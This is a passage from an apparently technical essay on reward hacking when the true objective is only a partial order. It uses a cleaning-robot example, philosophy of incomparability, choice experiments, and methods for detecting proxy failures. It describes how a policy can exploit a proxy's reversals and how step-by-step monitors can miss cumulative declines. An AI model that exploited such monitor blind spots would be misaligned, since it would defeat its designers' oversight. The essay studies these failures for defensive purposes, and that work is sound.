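The starting policy also links this definition to the containment test. A maximal policy is never worse than an available starting policy, while a non-maximal policy is worse than at least one. So a proxy passes the containment test exactly when no choice of starting policy would make its optimum count as a hack. Under a partial order, that optimum only has to be maximal, whereas under a complete ranking it would have to be truly optimal, which is far more than Laidlaw and colleagues require.

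Correlation is harder to keep because it needs averages and standard deviations, which a partial order doesn't define. If the objective is a list of rewards, we could require the proxy to correlate positively with each of them. Suppose the robot's base policy spends a quarter of its time on each room and a quarter idle, and idling earns nothing. The proxy (1, 1, 1) then has a correlation of 1/3 with each room's reward. But (3, 2, 1) correlates negatively with the kitchen's reward, because cleaning the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and the average is 1.5. If the robot never idles, no proxy can correlate positively with all three rooms' rewards, since at least one room earns no more than the average proxy reward.

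We can test whether a reward qualifies as a proxy by counting pairs, which does not require numerical values for the true objective. We draw pairs of policies or trajectories that the designer considers typical, keep those that the true objective ranks, and require the proxy to order more of them correctly than incorrectly. For the two-room robot, (3, 2, 1) orders all 12 ranked pairs correctly and (3, 1, −2) orders 8 correctly and 4 incorrectly, so both would qualify. Like the correlation condition, this test is meant to exclude rewards that were never plausible stand-ins for the objective. It does not recover the bound on how much true reward a new policy can lose, because that calculation depends on the sizes of the rewards.

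## What an incomparable pair means: arguments and studies of human choice

The cleaning robot's proxy (1, 0, 0) ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the household never ranked these two outcomes. The household may be happy with either, it may have a preference that nobody has found out, or it may care about the rooms in conflicting ways, so that no ranking is correct. These reasons support different definitions of hacking.

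### When either policy will do

Suppose the household has thought about {A} and {B,K} and told the robot it may clean either. A proxy that ranks {A} higher is then consistent with what the household allowed, so only reversals of ranked pairs should count as hacking. For fixed policies, this criterion is the same as both the dominance definition and the lenient reading of the linear-extension test.

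The inference from silence to permission fails if the household never considered the matter. People rarely tell a robot not to break a vase, but they would object if it did, so their silence suggests an unstated preference. Even if the household permits choosing {A} over {B,K}, that doesn't permit stopping at {A} when {A,B} is available. A designer therefore still needs the containment test for the final trained policy.

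Permitting moves between unranked policies can also lead to a loss when the proxy changes. Suppose the robot now cleans {A,K}, and the designer offers it {B} under the proxy (1, 3, 1), which scores {B} at 3 and {A,K} at 2. Later the designer offers it {A} under the proxy (3, 1, 1), which scores {A} at 3 and {B} at 1. Neither proxy has a reversal, and each move is between unranked policies, but the robot has gone from {A,K} to {A}, so the household has lost a clean kitchen and gained nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for a person who switches between legal and musical careers, each time accepting a slightly worse version.

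A single proxy without reversals cannot cause this, because its score would have to rise from {A,K} to {A}. A designer who revises the proxy should therefore check the moves together. Under every complete ranking that respects the objective, at least one of the robot's two moves is a mistake. The first is a mistake if {A,K} is better than {B}; otherwise the second is, because {B} is then better than {A}. The philosopher John Broome accepts such a sequence if the person disowns the earlier choice, which a designer may well do after deciding that the old proxy was wrong.

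### When a complete ranking exists but is unknown

Now suppose the household does rank every pair, but the designer knows only part of the ranking. The 2022 definition applies to the full ranking, so the proxy is either hackable or not. The linear extensions of the part the designer knows are the rankings the household might have. The designer should treat a reversal under any one of them as a risk and weigh it by its probability.

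The main objection to counting shares of extensions, that nothing justified the weights, is weaker here because the household's past choices, or those of similar households, are evidence about a real ranking. The designer can also ask the household. One question is enough to determine whether (1, 0, 0) is hackable, since it is unhackable exactly when the household prefers {A} to {B,K}.

However, the probability that a proxy is hackable is a poor measure of the risk. If the room values are drawn uniformly from all positive values that sum to one, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are each hackable with probability 75%. But (1, 0, 0) favours moving from {B,K} to {A}, which lowers the true value with probability 75%, and the average change is a loss of 1/3. The proxy (1, 1, 1) favours the opposite move, which lowers the true value with probability 25%, and the average change is a gain of 1/3. Both proxies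 fail the strict reading, since each conflicts with some extension. Not knowing the true values is therefore a reason to estimate the expected loss from the moves that training is likely to make, which takes more information than any yes-or-no definition uses.

### When values conflict

Philosophers use the small improvement argument, the one about the lawyer and the clarinettist, to show that some pairs are unranked even when nobody is ignorant of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives its general form:

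1. x is neither better nor worse than y.
2. x⁺ is better than x.
3. x⁺ is not better than y.
4. So x is not better than y, worse than y or equally good.

The second and third lines together rule out a tie. The argument is older than Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Most opponents accept the logic and dispute the premises. On one view, the careers are ranked or tied but we can't tell which, so a premise may be false without our noticing. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend complete comparability from the way language works. They argue that for every comparative, such as "redder" or "better", if x and y can each be compared with itself, then one is at least as red or as good as the other. Some of their arguments use the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not. Two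 incomparable careers would then have to be both good or both not good, however different they were. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to these arguments and defend the possibility of incomparable values.

If Dorr and colleagues are right, every apparent conflict of value is either a tie or a ranking that is hidden or vague. But their thesis concerns the word "better". A designer can still write down an objective that ranks one policy above another only when three reward functions agree, and that objective leaves some pairs of policies unranked whatever "better" means in English.

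Broome and others hold that "better" is vague, like "bald". A sharpening is one way of making a vague word precise, and a comparison is settled only if it holds on every sharpening. On each sharpening, one career is better or they are equally good, but different sharpenings give different answers, so the first and third premises are unsettled instead of true.

On this view, a proxy is definitely hackable if it is hackable on every sharpening and definitely unhackable if it is hackable on none. Otherwise, there is no fact of the matter. If every linear extension counts as a sharpening, the lenient and strict readings mark the boundaries between these three cases. The proxy (1, −1, 0) is definitely hackable, (0, 0, 0) is definitely unhackable, and (1, 0, 0) is hackable on some sharpenings but not others.

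Suppose instead that only the rankings from the room values (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4) count as sharpenings. The proxy (1, 1, 1) conflicts with each, so it is definitely hackable. But it conflicts with each on a different pair, so there is no pair that it definitely misranks.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. The legal career could be improved little by little until it is clearly better than the musical one. If the two careers start out truly incomparable, then at some point the legal career is definitely not worse, but it is unclear whether it is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that the legal career is then simply better, so this cannot be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports many counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also raises doubts about the argument and offers a model in which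 vague comparisons and incomparable items coexist. Another objection is that we can settle whether a borderline man is bald by stipulating a meaning for "bald", but stipulating that law is the better career doesn't settle whether it really is better.

**Parity.** The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the conclusion of the small improvement argument but holds that the two items may still be "on a par", a fourth positive relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using a series of sculptors. The series starts with Michelangelo, each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in creativity cannot make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including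 Michelangelo.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". If so, it resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap.

In Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of parity, one item is better than another if it is rationally required to prefer it, and two items are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. A proxy that agrees with one permissible ranking throughout then makes no mistake, which supports the lenient reading. The vagueness and ignorance views can use the same set of complete rankings, but the three views differ on what it means to match just one. On the ignorance view, the rankings are guesses at a hidden truth, so matching one is a gamble. On the vagueness view, they are sharpenings, so matching one is neither right nor wrong. On Rabinowicz's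 view, they are permissible preferences, so matching one is acceptable.

If two policies are not related in any way, the right test depends on what justifies a choice. Sen holds that choosing a maximal option is justified, which again supports the lenient reading. Chang holds that a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options. On that view, a proxy's ranking of a truly incomparable pair is never justified, so the strict test is the natural one.

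The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Caspar Hare with a complication that arises when results depend on chance. Suppose the robot tosses a coin. Policy X cleans {A,K} on heads and {B,K} on tails, while policy Y cleans {B} on heads and {A} on tails. However the coin lands, the household cannot rank the two results. But X gives the same chances of a clean attic and a clean bedroom as Y, and always cleans the kitchen too. If dominance depends on expected rewards, X dominates Y, and a proxy that favours Y has a reversal. Someone who compares the results separately for heads and for tails would find no pair that the proxy misranks.

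### Objectives built from conflicting principles

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that a person who cannot say which of two actions is better may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off. Learning systems usually treat such an answer as uninformative or as a near tie. Eckersley proposes giving these systems partially ordered objectives.

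The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which show that some plausible principles cannot all hold in one complete ranking. One of them, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a cycle of four populations:

- w₁ is a population of people with very high welfare.
- w₂ makes those people slightly better off and adds many people whose lives are barely worth living. One principle is that this does not make things worse.
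- w₃ has as many people as w₂, all at the same very low positive welfare. If w₂ added enough people, a principle against inequality makes w₃ at least as good as w₂.
- w₄ makes everyone in w₃ slightly better off, so it is better than w₃. But everyone's welfare is still very low, and a principle about quality makes w₁ at least as good as w₄.

A complete ranking would have to put w₄ above w₃, w₃ at least as high as w₂, w₂ at least as high as w₁, and w₁ at least as high as w₄, which would put w₄ above itself.

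A partial order can avoid the cycle by leaving some of these pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that leaving one unranked is never enough. If every constraint in the cycle but the last holds, transitivity ranks the last pair in the opposite direction from what its constraint requires. At least two constraints must therefore be uncertain.

The robot's three owners, for example, have a majority cycle ({A} over {B}, {B} over {K} and {K} over {A}). Dropping only the comparison between {K} and {A} does not make them incomparable, because the other two comparisons together still put {A} above {K}. Dropping a second comparison as well, such as the one between {B} and {K}, does make them incomparable.

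Depending on how the principles are worded, leaving pairs unranked can fail to satisfy fewer of them. The principle about adding people requires only that w₂ not be worse than w₁, so an unranked pair satisfies it. If w₁ is unranked against the other three populations, only the principle about quality is not satisfied.

Partial orders of this kind weaken the lenient test. Any proxy that gives each option a number must break at least one constraint in the cycle. For example, the proxy (3, 2, 1) ranks {A} above {K}, against the majority. If the designer has left that pair unranked to avoid the contradiction, the proxy has no reversal, but it still conflicts with the majority. Recording which principle each gap came from is therefore useful.

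Eckersley's second theorem covers an objective that gives a probability to each comparison, such as a 70% chance that x is better than y. If n constraints form a cycle, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Eckersley derives this by using the probabilities of the steps in a chain to bound the probability of the comparison between its two ends. A shorter argument is that every complete ranking violates at least one of the n constraints, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n.

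For a cycle of four, some principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. The bound is exact for the robot's owners, whose majority preferences form a cycle of three. They rank the single rooms A, B, K; B, K, A; and K, A, B, so following the ranking of a randomly chosen owner violates each majority preference with probability 1/3.

Neither theorem determines what an agent should do with an unranked pair. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, and calls none of them ideal. Doing nothing is also a policy, and for the robot it is worse than every other policy. An agent that uses probabilities can act when the best option leads by some margin and ask for supervision otherwise.

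### What people do when they need not choose

Drago and colleagues report that Aumann, in arguing against completeness, claims that forcing people to decide when they cannot choose violates their rationality. The robot's household shows how this could happen. Suppose the household cannot rank {A} against {B}, or {B} against {A,K}, and tosses a coin whenever someone insists on an answer. With probability 1/4, it picks {A} over {B} and {B} over {A,K}. Since it firmly prefers {A,K} to {A}, its answers form a cycle that no reward function fits.

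Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants chose from all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose every time. The other could select "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second if that menu came up at the end. A quarter of the participants received the headset they finally chose from a randomly drawn menu.

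About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred at almost half of the menus. The researchers called a person consistent if their choices contained no cycles, such as choosing x over y one time and y over x another.

| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (both experiments) | 128 | 154 |
| Consistent choices | 57% | 71% |
| Consistent, least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
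| Consistent, most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |
| Consistent, after subtracting the rate for random choices | 57% | 61% |

The overall difference is statistically significant when the experiments are combined (p = 0.018) but not in either one alone. Part of it is because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Simulated people who chose at random from the same menus were consistent about 10% of the time in the group that could defer, and almost never in the forced group. Subtracting those rates reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. The results fit Aumann's claim better when participants are separated by their answers to a questionnaire on indecisiveness, since forcing seems to have affected only the indecisive. A further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency between the groups.

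The researchers also compared two models of the people who deferred. One assumes a complete ranking, and the other assumes an incomplete ranking and predicts that people choose only when one option is at least as good as all the rest. The incomplete model fitted 81% of these people better than the complete model did, and it fitted 30% perfectly. For one participant, it recovered a partial order in which headsets v and z were each better than w and y, but v and z were unranked against each other. Every deferral is an error under the complete model, and these people all deferred at least once, so the 81% is weaker evidence than it seems.

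It is harder to tell whether people deferred from ignorance or from conflict. Sen similarly distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which more information could remove, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved conflicts of value. Participants could try out the headsets before their final choice in the first experiment but not in the second. They deferred about equally often in both. This suggests that they weren't mainly waiting for information, although deferring also cost less in the second experiment. Some incompleteness may have been tentative, because the odds of an inconsistent choice in the forced group fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though nobody received new information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

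Earlier studies leave the same doubt about why people decline to choose. Drago and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 finding that people put off choosing more often when the options conflict, and Ravi Dhar's 1997 finding that they also do so when the options are similarly attractive. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which people could choose between two uncertain prospects or let a random device decide. Half of them used the device more than once. Of these, about half would never pay a small amount to use it, which fits an incomplete ranking, but about a third always would, which suggests that they liked randomising. A designer should therefore not assume that a refusal to choose always has the same cause. Asking people why they refused would show which definition of hacking applies.

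### When annotators disagree

Data for training language models usually combine answers from many annotators, and a pair may be unranked because the annotators disagree. The comparisons they all agree on form a partial order, with each annotator corresponding to one true reward. The usual method fits a Bradley–Terry model instead of using this order. The model gives each option a single score, and the probability of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their scores.

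Drago and colleagues review several results on what this does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed that when annotators judge by different criteria, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many others each one beats, totaled over all voters' rankings. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences and may favor the majority's preferences over the minority's. Ge and colleagues (2024) showed that the method can learn a reward that contradicts a preference all the annotators share. The learned reward then has a reversal with the partial order and fails even the lenient test.

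To illustrate the Borda result, suppose the robot's three owners value the rooms at (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4), and each compares all eight policies. Across the three rankings, each one-room policy wins 7 comparisons, each two-room policy wins 14, and the whole house wins 21. The learned scores therefore rank policies as room values of (1, 1, 1) would. This proxy reverses none of the comparisons the owners share, but it is hackable relative to each owner. It also ties {A} with {B}, although two owners prefer {A} and the third prefers {B}.

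Combined answers also hide the source of a disagreement. If two thirds of the answers favour {A} over {B}, two people may firmly prefer {A} and a third firmly prefer {B}, or one person may be unsure and answer differently each time. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases. Firm disagreement is a conflict of values, while changing answers suggest ignorance or a near tie.

### Learning from "incomparable" answers

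Drago and colleagues' framework keeps the annotator's fourth answer, "incomparable", and tries to learn from it. It assumes that the annotator judges each trajectory on several objectives, such as speed and safety, and that the answer depends on the differences between the two trajectories. A suitable model must meet three conditions:

- If one trajectory is far better on every objective, the most likely answer is that it is better.
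- If the differences are close to zero, the most likely answer is "equivalent".
- If one trajectory is far better on some objectives and far worse on the rest, the most likely answer is "incomparable".

Fitting such a model means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed answers. Ideally the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every model that meets the conditions has a loss that is not convex in the differences for at least one of the four answers.

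The proof uses differences of the form (x, −x), where a gain in speed comes with an equal loss of safety. At both extremes of x, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability p is above 1/4 and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex function that levels off in both directions must be constant, so the probability of "incomparable" is p for every x. At x = 0, "equivalent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.

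Towards the extremes, the probability of "equivalent" must fall below p. If it levelled off above zero in either direction, convexity would prevent it from being higher at x = 0, so it must fall to zero. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining probability, 1 − p, and since each must stay below p, neither can fall to zero. By the same argument, both are constant. With three answers constant, "equivalent" must be constant too, so its probability is zero even at x = 0, where it should be the most likely answer. This contradiction shows that no such model exists.

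Drago and colleagues therefore accept a loss that is not convex. In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If s and t are the differences in speed and safety, the scores are

better: (s + t)/2
worse: −(s + t)/2
equivalent: α
incomparable: γ|s − t|/√2 + β.

The table shows the probabilities for α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Difference (speed, safety) | Better | Worse | Equivalent | Incomparable |
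|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (2, 2) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| (2, −2) | 11% | 11% | 31% | 47% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The score for "incomparable" grows when the differences vary in size, even if they all favour the same trajectory. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ still makes a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" whenever one trajectory dominates the other. With four or more objectives, no γ does this and also meets the three conditions.

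The answers also only partly identify the objectives. With two objectives, they determine the sum of the two, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. Every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, but the learned objectives may leave out some of the true trade-offs. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, so the answers alone cannot establish which policies dominate which.

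Discarding the "incomparable" answers makes the learning problem easier, because in this model only those answers make the loss non-convex. If they are kept, a method that gets stuck in a local solution may have an extra error. The bound on that error grows with the share of incomparable pairs and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues avoid this by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex ones.

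Discarding incomparable pairs removes the evidence of where the objectives conflict. Suppose annotators state a preference between two car trips only when one is at least as fast and as safe as the other and better in one respect. Once the other pairs are discarded, the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.999, 0.001) both predict every remaining preference correctly. The trade-off in the learned reward then depends on noise in the answers, which pairs happened to be compared, or the defaults of the training method. An agent trained on that reward will still apply the trade-off to every choice between speed and safety, and nothing in the remaining data shows that the annotators refused to make it.

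## Detection: what proofs and counts show

Detecting a proxy failure means comparing policies by the true objective, but an incomplete objective doesn't rank every pair. Fewer comparisons mean fewer reversals and more maximal policies, so the reversal and containment tests flag fewer cases. The strict test, which accepts a rise in the proxy only if the new policy dominates the old one, flags more.

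### What deleting comparisons does

Suppose we delete some comparisons from a true objective without ties, and the remaining comparisons are still transitive. If the proxy agreed with a deleted comparison, that pair now fails the strict test, because the policy with the higher proxy score no longer dominates the other. If the proxy reversed the comparison, the pair no longer counts as a reversal but still fails the strict test. Deleting comparisons therefore never adds reversals or removes failures of the strict test.

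A policy is maximal unless another policy dominates it, so deleting comparisons can add maximal policies but never remove any. A proxy that passed the containment test therefore still passes, and one that failed may now pass. Coverage becomes harder when maximal policies are added, because the proxy's optimum has to match those too.

The table shows this for the robot whose battery lasts for two rooms and the proxy (3, −2, 2), which penalises a clean bedroom. The proxy strictly ranks 20 of the 21 pairs of policies and gives {A,K} the highest score, 5. Each row includes only some of the comparisons from the row above.

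| True objective | Ranked pairs | Reversals | Maximal policies | Is {A,K} maximal? | Failures of the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking from the rewards (1, 1.5, 2) | 21 | 9 | 1 | no | 9 |
| Adding a room is better | 12 | 3 | 3 | yes | 12 |
| Cleaning anything is better than cleaning nothing | 6 | 1 | 6 | yes | 16 |
| No comparisons | 0 | 0 | 7 | yes | 20 |

The robot behaves the same way in all four rows. A designer could eliminate every reversal by removing every comparison from the objective, so a low count of reversals is reassuring only if the objective ranks many pairs.

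When the true objective is a list of rewards, adding a reward usually makes some policies incomparable that could be ranked before, although it can also rank policies that were tied. Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023), in *Multi-Objective Archiving*, point out that two options become much more likely to be incomparable as the number of objectives grows. If the rewards are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two random policies dominates the other is 2^(1−k) for k rewards, or 50% for two rewards, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real objectives are often positively correlated, which makes dominance more common.

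### Better, worse or undetermined

Suppose a monitor (a person or a program) compares each new policy with an older one. Apart from ties, its verdict can be better, worse or undetermined. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) builds a similar distinction into training. The method ranks one response above another only if its results on a set of checks dominate the other's, and it leaves both conflicting and identical results unordered. A monitor should distinguish these two cases, because only conflicting results mean that something measured has become worse.

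A monitor with only two outputs must count "undetermined" moves as either safe or failures. Suppose the household has the complete ranking from (1, 1.5, 2), but has told the designer only that adding a room is better. Of the 20 possible moves that raise the proxy (3, −2, 2), 8 are better under the stated objective, 3 are worse and 9 are undetermined. Under the household's complete ranking, 6 of the 9 undetermined moves are worse and 3 are better.

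| Treatment of "undetermined" | Alarms | Missed declines | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Failure | 12 | 0 | 3 |

If the household is happy with either policy in each unranked pair, the first row has no missed declines and the second has nine false alarms. A separate verdict avoids both errors and shows which pairs the designer should ask about, but the designer still needs the answers.

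### Declines that no single step shows

A monitor that treats "undetermined" as safe and compares each policy only with the one before it can also miss a failure, even when the stated objective ranks the current policy below an earlier one.

Under a complete ranking, a monitor that checks each training step for a decline cannot miss an overall decline. Suppose training passes through policies π₀, π₁, …, πₙ and no step is a decline. Because the ranking is complete, "not worse" means "at least as good", so each policy is at least as good as the one before and, by transitivity, πₙ is at least as good as π₀. An overall decline must therefore include at least one declining step.

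Under a partial order, a policy that is not worse than the previous one may be incomparable with it. If each policy in a sequence is incomparable with the one before, the last may still be better than the first, worse than it, or incomparable with it. For example, suppose training on the robot's proxy (3, −2, 2) starts with a robot that cleans nothing.

| Policy | Proxy score | Compared with the previous policy | Compared with the start | Compared with all earlier policies |
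|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | – | – | – |
| {A,B} | 1 | better | better | worse than none |
| {K} | 2 | undetermined | better | worse than none |
| {A} | 3 | undetermined | better | worse than {A,B} |

The proxy rises at every step, and no single step is a decline under the true objective. But over several steps, the robot goes from cleaning the attic and the bedroom to cleaning only the attic, which is strictly worse. Comparing each policy with the starting one does not reveal this decline, because the robot starts by cleaning nothing, and cleaning any room is better than that.

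This can happen only if the proxy has a reversal, since its score has to rise from {A,B} to {A}. The monitor misses the reversal because the robot never moves directly between those two policies. For the two-room robot, such a detour can hide two of this proxy's three reversals: {A,B} to {A} through {K}, and {B,K} to {K} through {A,B}. It cannot hide the third, from {B} to cleaning nothing, because every other policy is better than cleaning nothing, so the last step would always be a decline. If the designer revises the proxy during training, the same kind of sequence can happen without any reversal, as with the earlier moves from {A,K} to {B} to {A}.

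Smaller steps do not remove the problem. The car's proxy was 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × safety + 0.01 × honking. Suppose one update raises speed by 0.001 and lowers safety by 0.002, so the proxy rises by 0.0001. The next lowers speed by 0.002, raises safety by 0.001 and raises honking by 0.2, so the proxy rises by 0.0009. Each update improves one true reward and worsens the other, so both verdicts are "undetermined", but after both updates the car is slower and less safe.

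### Comparing with every earlier policy

The remedy is to compare each new policy with all earlier ones. This catches every decline that the objective ranks, but a run with 1,000 saved policies needs up to 499,500 comparisons instead of 999. That takes little computation if each policy has a few measured rewards, but a lot of work if a person has to judge each comparison.

The monitor can discard any earlier policy y that another earlier policy x dominates, because if y dominates the new policy, then x does too. Under a complete ranking without ties, this leaves only the best policy so far. Under a partial order, it leaves a possibly large set of mutually incomparable policies. In the robot example, the monitor never needs to keep more than three policies, but with 20 rooms there are 184,756 ways to clean exactly 10, and none of these dominates another.

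Researchers who optimise several objectives at once have studied what happens when such an archive has a size limit. Li and colleagues describe an archive with room for three solutions, a, b and c. A new solution d replaces b because it lies in a less crowded region, and then e replaces d for the same reason. But b dominates e, so the archive is worse than two steps earlier. They report that on some benchmark problems, most of the final solutions from three well-known algorithms were dominated by others the same search had generated. They also cite a proof by Joshua Knowles and David Corne that no archive limited to N solutions can always keep N undominated ones, even when the search has found that many.

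A monitor with limited memory can still detect large declines. One method that Li and colleagues review stores representative policies, so that every earlier policy has a representative at most ε worse on each reward. If an earlier policy beats the new one by more than ε on every reward, its representative also beats the new one on every reward, and the monitor raises an alarm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the number of objectives is fixed, the number of stored policies stays bounded however long training runs. The guarantee does not cover a large loss on one reward with no change in the others, as happened when the robot lost the clean bedroom.

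### Looking for reversals in a sample

A designer can also look for reversals before training. With a complete list of n policies, this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A robot with 100 rooms has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so the designer can check only a sample.

A related problem in computer science is monotonicity testing. Suppose the proxy only passes or fails each policy. It respects the true objective if, whenever it passes a policy, it also passes every policy that dominates that one. With probability at least 2/3, the tester must accept any proxy that respects the true objective, and with at least the same probability it must reject any proxy that would need at least a share ε of its verdicts changed to do so. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, study policies that are subsets of n rooms, ordered like the robot's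 policies. They prove that the number of policies to check must grow almost as fast as √n, even if the tester chooses each one after seeing the previous results. A method from 2018 needs about √n checks, apart from logarithmic factors.

For an arbitrary partial order of n policies, *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) cites an earlier result that a random sample of √(n/ε) policies is enough, up to a constant factor. With a million policies and ε = 0.01, √(n/ε) is 10,000.

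These numbers are small because the tester is designed to detect only widespread errors. A proxy with one reversal among 2¹⁰⁰ policies would almost certainly pass. This seriously limits the tester's use for detecting hacking, since optimisation may lead an agent to the rare policies that the proxy misranks.

The choice of pairs also matters. *Transitive-Closure Spanners* (2008) gives an example with 2n items, including two middle items, one ranked just below the other. Of the remaining items, n − 1 rank just below the lower middle item and n − 1 rank just above the upper one. Suppose the proxy passes the lower half and fails the upper half. With n = 50, it reverses 2,500 pairs, but only one of the 99 pairs of direct neighbours. A test that compares only direct neighbours will probably miss this error, even though it affects half the verdicts. The step-by-step monitor has a similar weakness,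 because it checks only the pairs that training places next to each other.

### Counting and representing orders

The reversal and containment tests are easy to compute for a list of policies, but definitions based on linear extensions can be much harder. The robot's order has 48 extensions. With four rooms there are 1,680,384, and with five about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, which makes listing them all impractical.

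Counting the complete rankings consistent with a partial order is also hard, even without listing them. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Ha and Haddawy explain that such counting problems are considered even harder than NP-complete problems. Dittmer and Pak (2018) show in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* that counting remains #P-complete when no three items form a chain, and also when the order consists of the comparisons on which just two complete rankings agree. A designer with only two criteria, such as speed and safety, can therefore face the hard problem.

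The standard exact method builds each ranking from the bottom and stores one count for every set of items that could be placed first. For five rooms it needs 7,581 counts, but in the worst case it needs 2ⁿ for n items. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (2026) settles a question open since 2013 by reducing the time to about 1.791ⁿ, ignoring smaller factors. The time still grows exponentially, but for 50 policies it falls from roughly 10¹⁵ steps to 5 × 10¹².

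The share reading, under which a proxy is hackable if it conflicts with enough of the extensions, doesn't need an exact count. Ha and Haddawy describe a way to draw extensions almost uniformly at random. Their method starts from any extension and repeatedly picks two neighbouring items, swapping them if the partial order allows it and a coin toss comes up tails. The number of swaps needed grows roughly as n³ log n. A sample of 10,000 extensions estimates the share to within about one percentage point. The lack of any reason to weight all extensions equally is therefore a stronger objection to the share reading than the shortage of computing power.

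Representing the objective by a list of utilities that must all agree raises a different difficulty. Drago and colleagues prove that finding the shortest such list is NP-hard, because its length equals the order's dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those of the order. Even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. But monitoring doesn't require the shortest list. Drago and colleagues give a fast method that covers the order with chains, which are sets of items that are all comparable to one another, and builds one ranking per chain. The number of rankings equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable items. For the robot this is three, which is also the minimum. For ten rooms the method produces 252 rankings, although ten would be enough.

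### Testing dominance with a flow

When a designer has ranked only trajectories, one policy dominates another only if the cumulative-sum test holds for every linear extension. Drago and colleagues found no fast way to check this and conjectured that the problem is computationally hard. A 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen leads to a fast method, at least when the number of trajectories is manageable.

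The first step is to restate their condition. An upper set is a set of trajectories that, for each of its members, also contains every better trajectory. The best n trajectories in a linear extension always form an upper set. Conversely, we can turn any upper set into the top of a linear extension by ranking its members first and everything else below them. So π weakly dominates π′ exactly when

π(U) ≥ π′(U) for every upper set U,

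where π(U) is the probability that π produces a trajectory in U. For the robot, this replaces 48 extensions, with seven sums each, by 18 upper sets, leaving out the empty set and the set of all outcomes.

Checking every upper set is still impractical for large orders. Six rooms give 64 outcomes but more than 7.8 million upper sets, and *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) notes that counting such sets is #P-complete. Strassen's theorem gives an equivalent test that doesn't require listing them. In the finite form that Tripathi (2019) states in *Determinantal processes and stochastic domination*, the condition holds exactly when we can pair the outcomes of the two policies, preserving each policy's outcome probabilities, so that π's outcome is always at least as good as π′'s. In other words, we can turn the distribution under π′ into the one under π by moving probability only from worse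 outcomes to better ones.

Gabrielli and Minelli (2014), in *Stochastic Monotonicity from an Eulerian Viewpoint*, prove that this is equivalent to a flow through a network with an arrow from each outcome to those directly above it. For six rooms, the network has only 192 arrows. If Q(x, y) is the probability that flows from x to y, the gain in expected utility is

Σ Q(x, y) (u(y) − u(x)),

which cannot be negative, because every arrow leads to a better outcome.

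Suppose the robot's old policy cleans {A} with probability 0.4, {K} with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.2. The new policy cleans {A,B} with probability 0.3, {A,K} with probability 0.4 and {K} with probability 0.3. The following flow shows that the new policy dominates.

| Old outcome | Probability | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.4 | 0.3 to {A,B}, 0.1 to {A,K} |
| {K} | 0.4 | 0.3 to {A,K}, 0.1 stays at {K} |
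| nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 to {K} |

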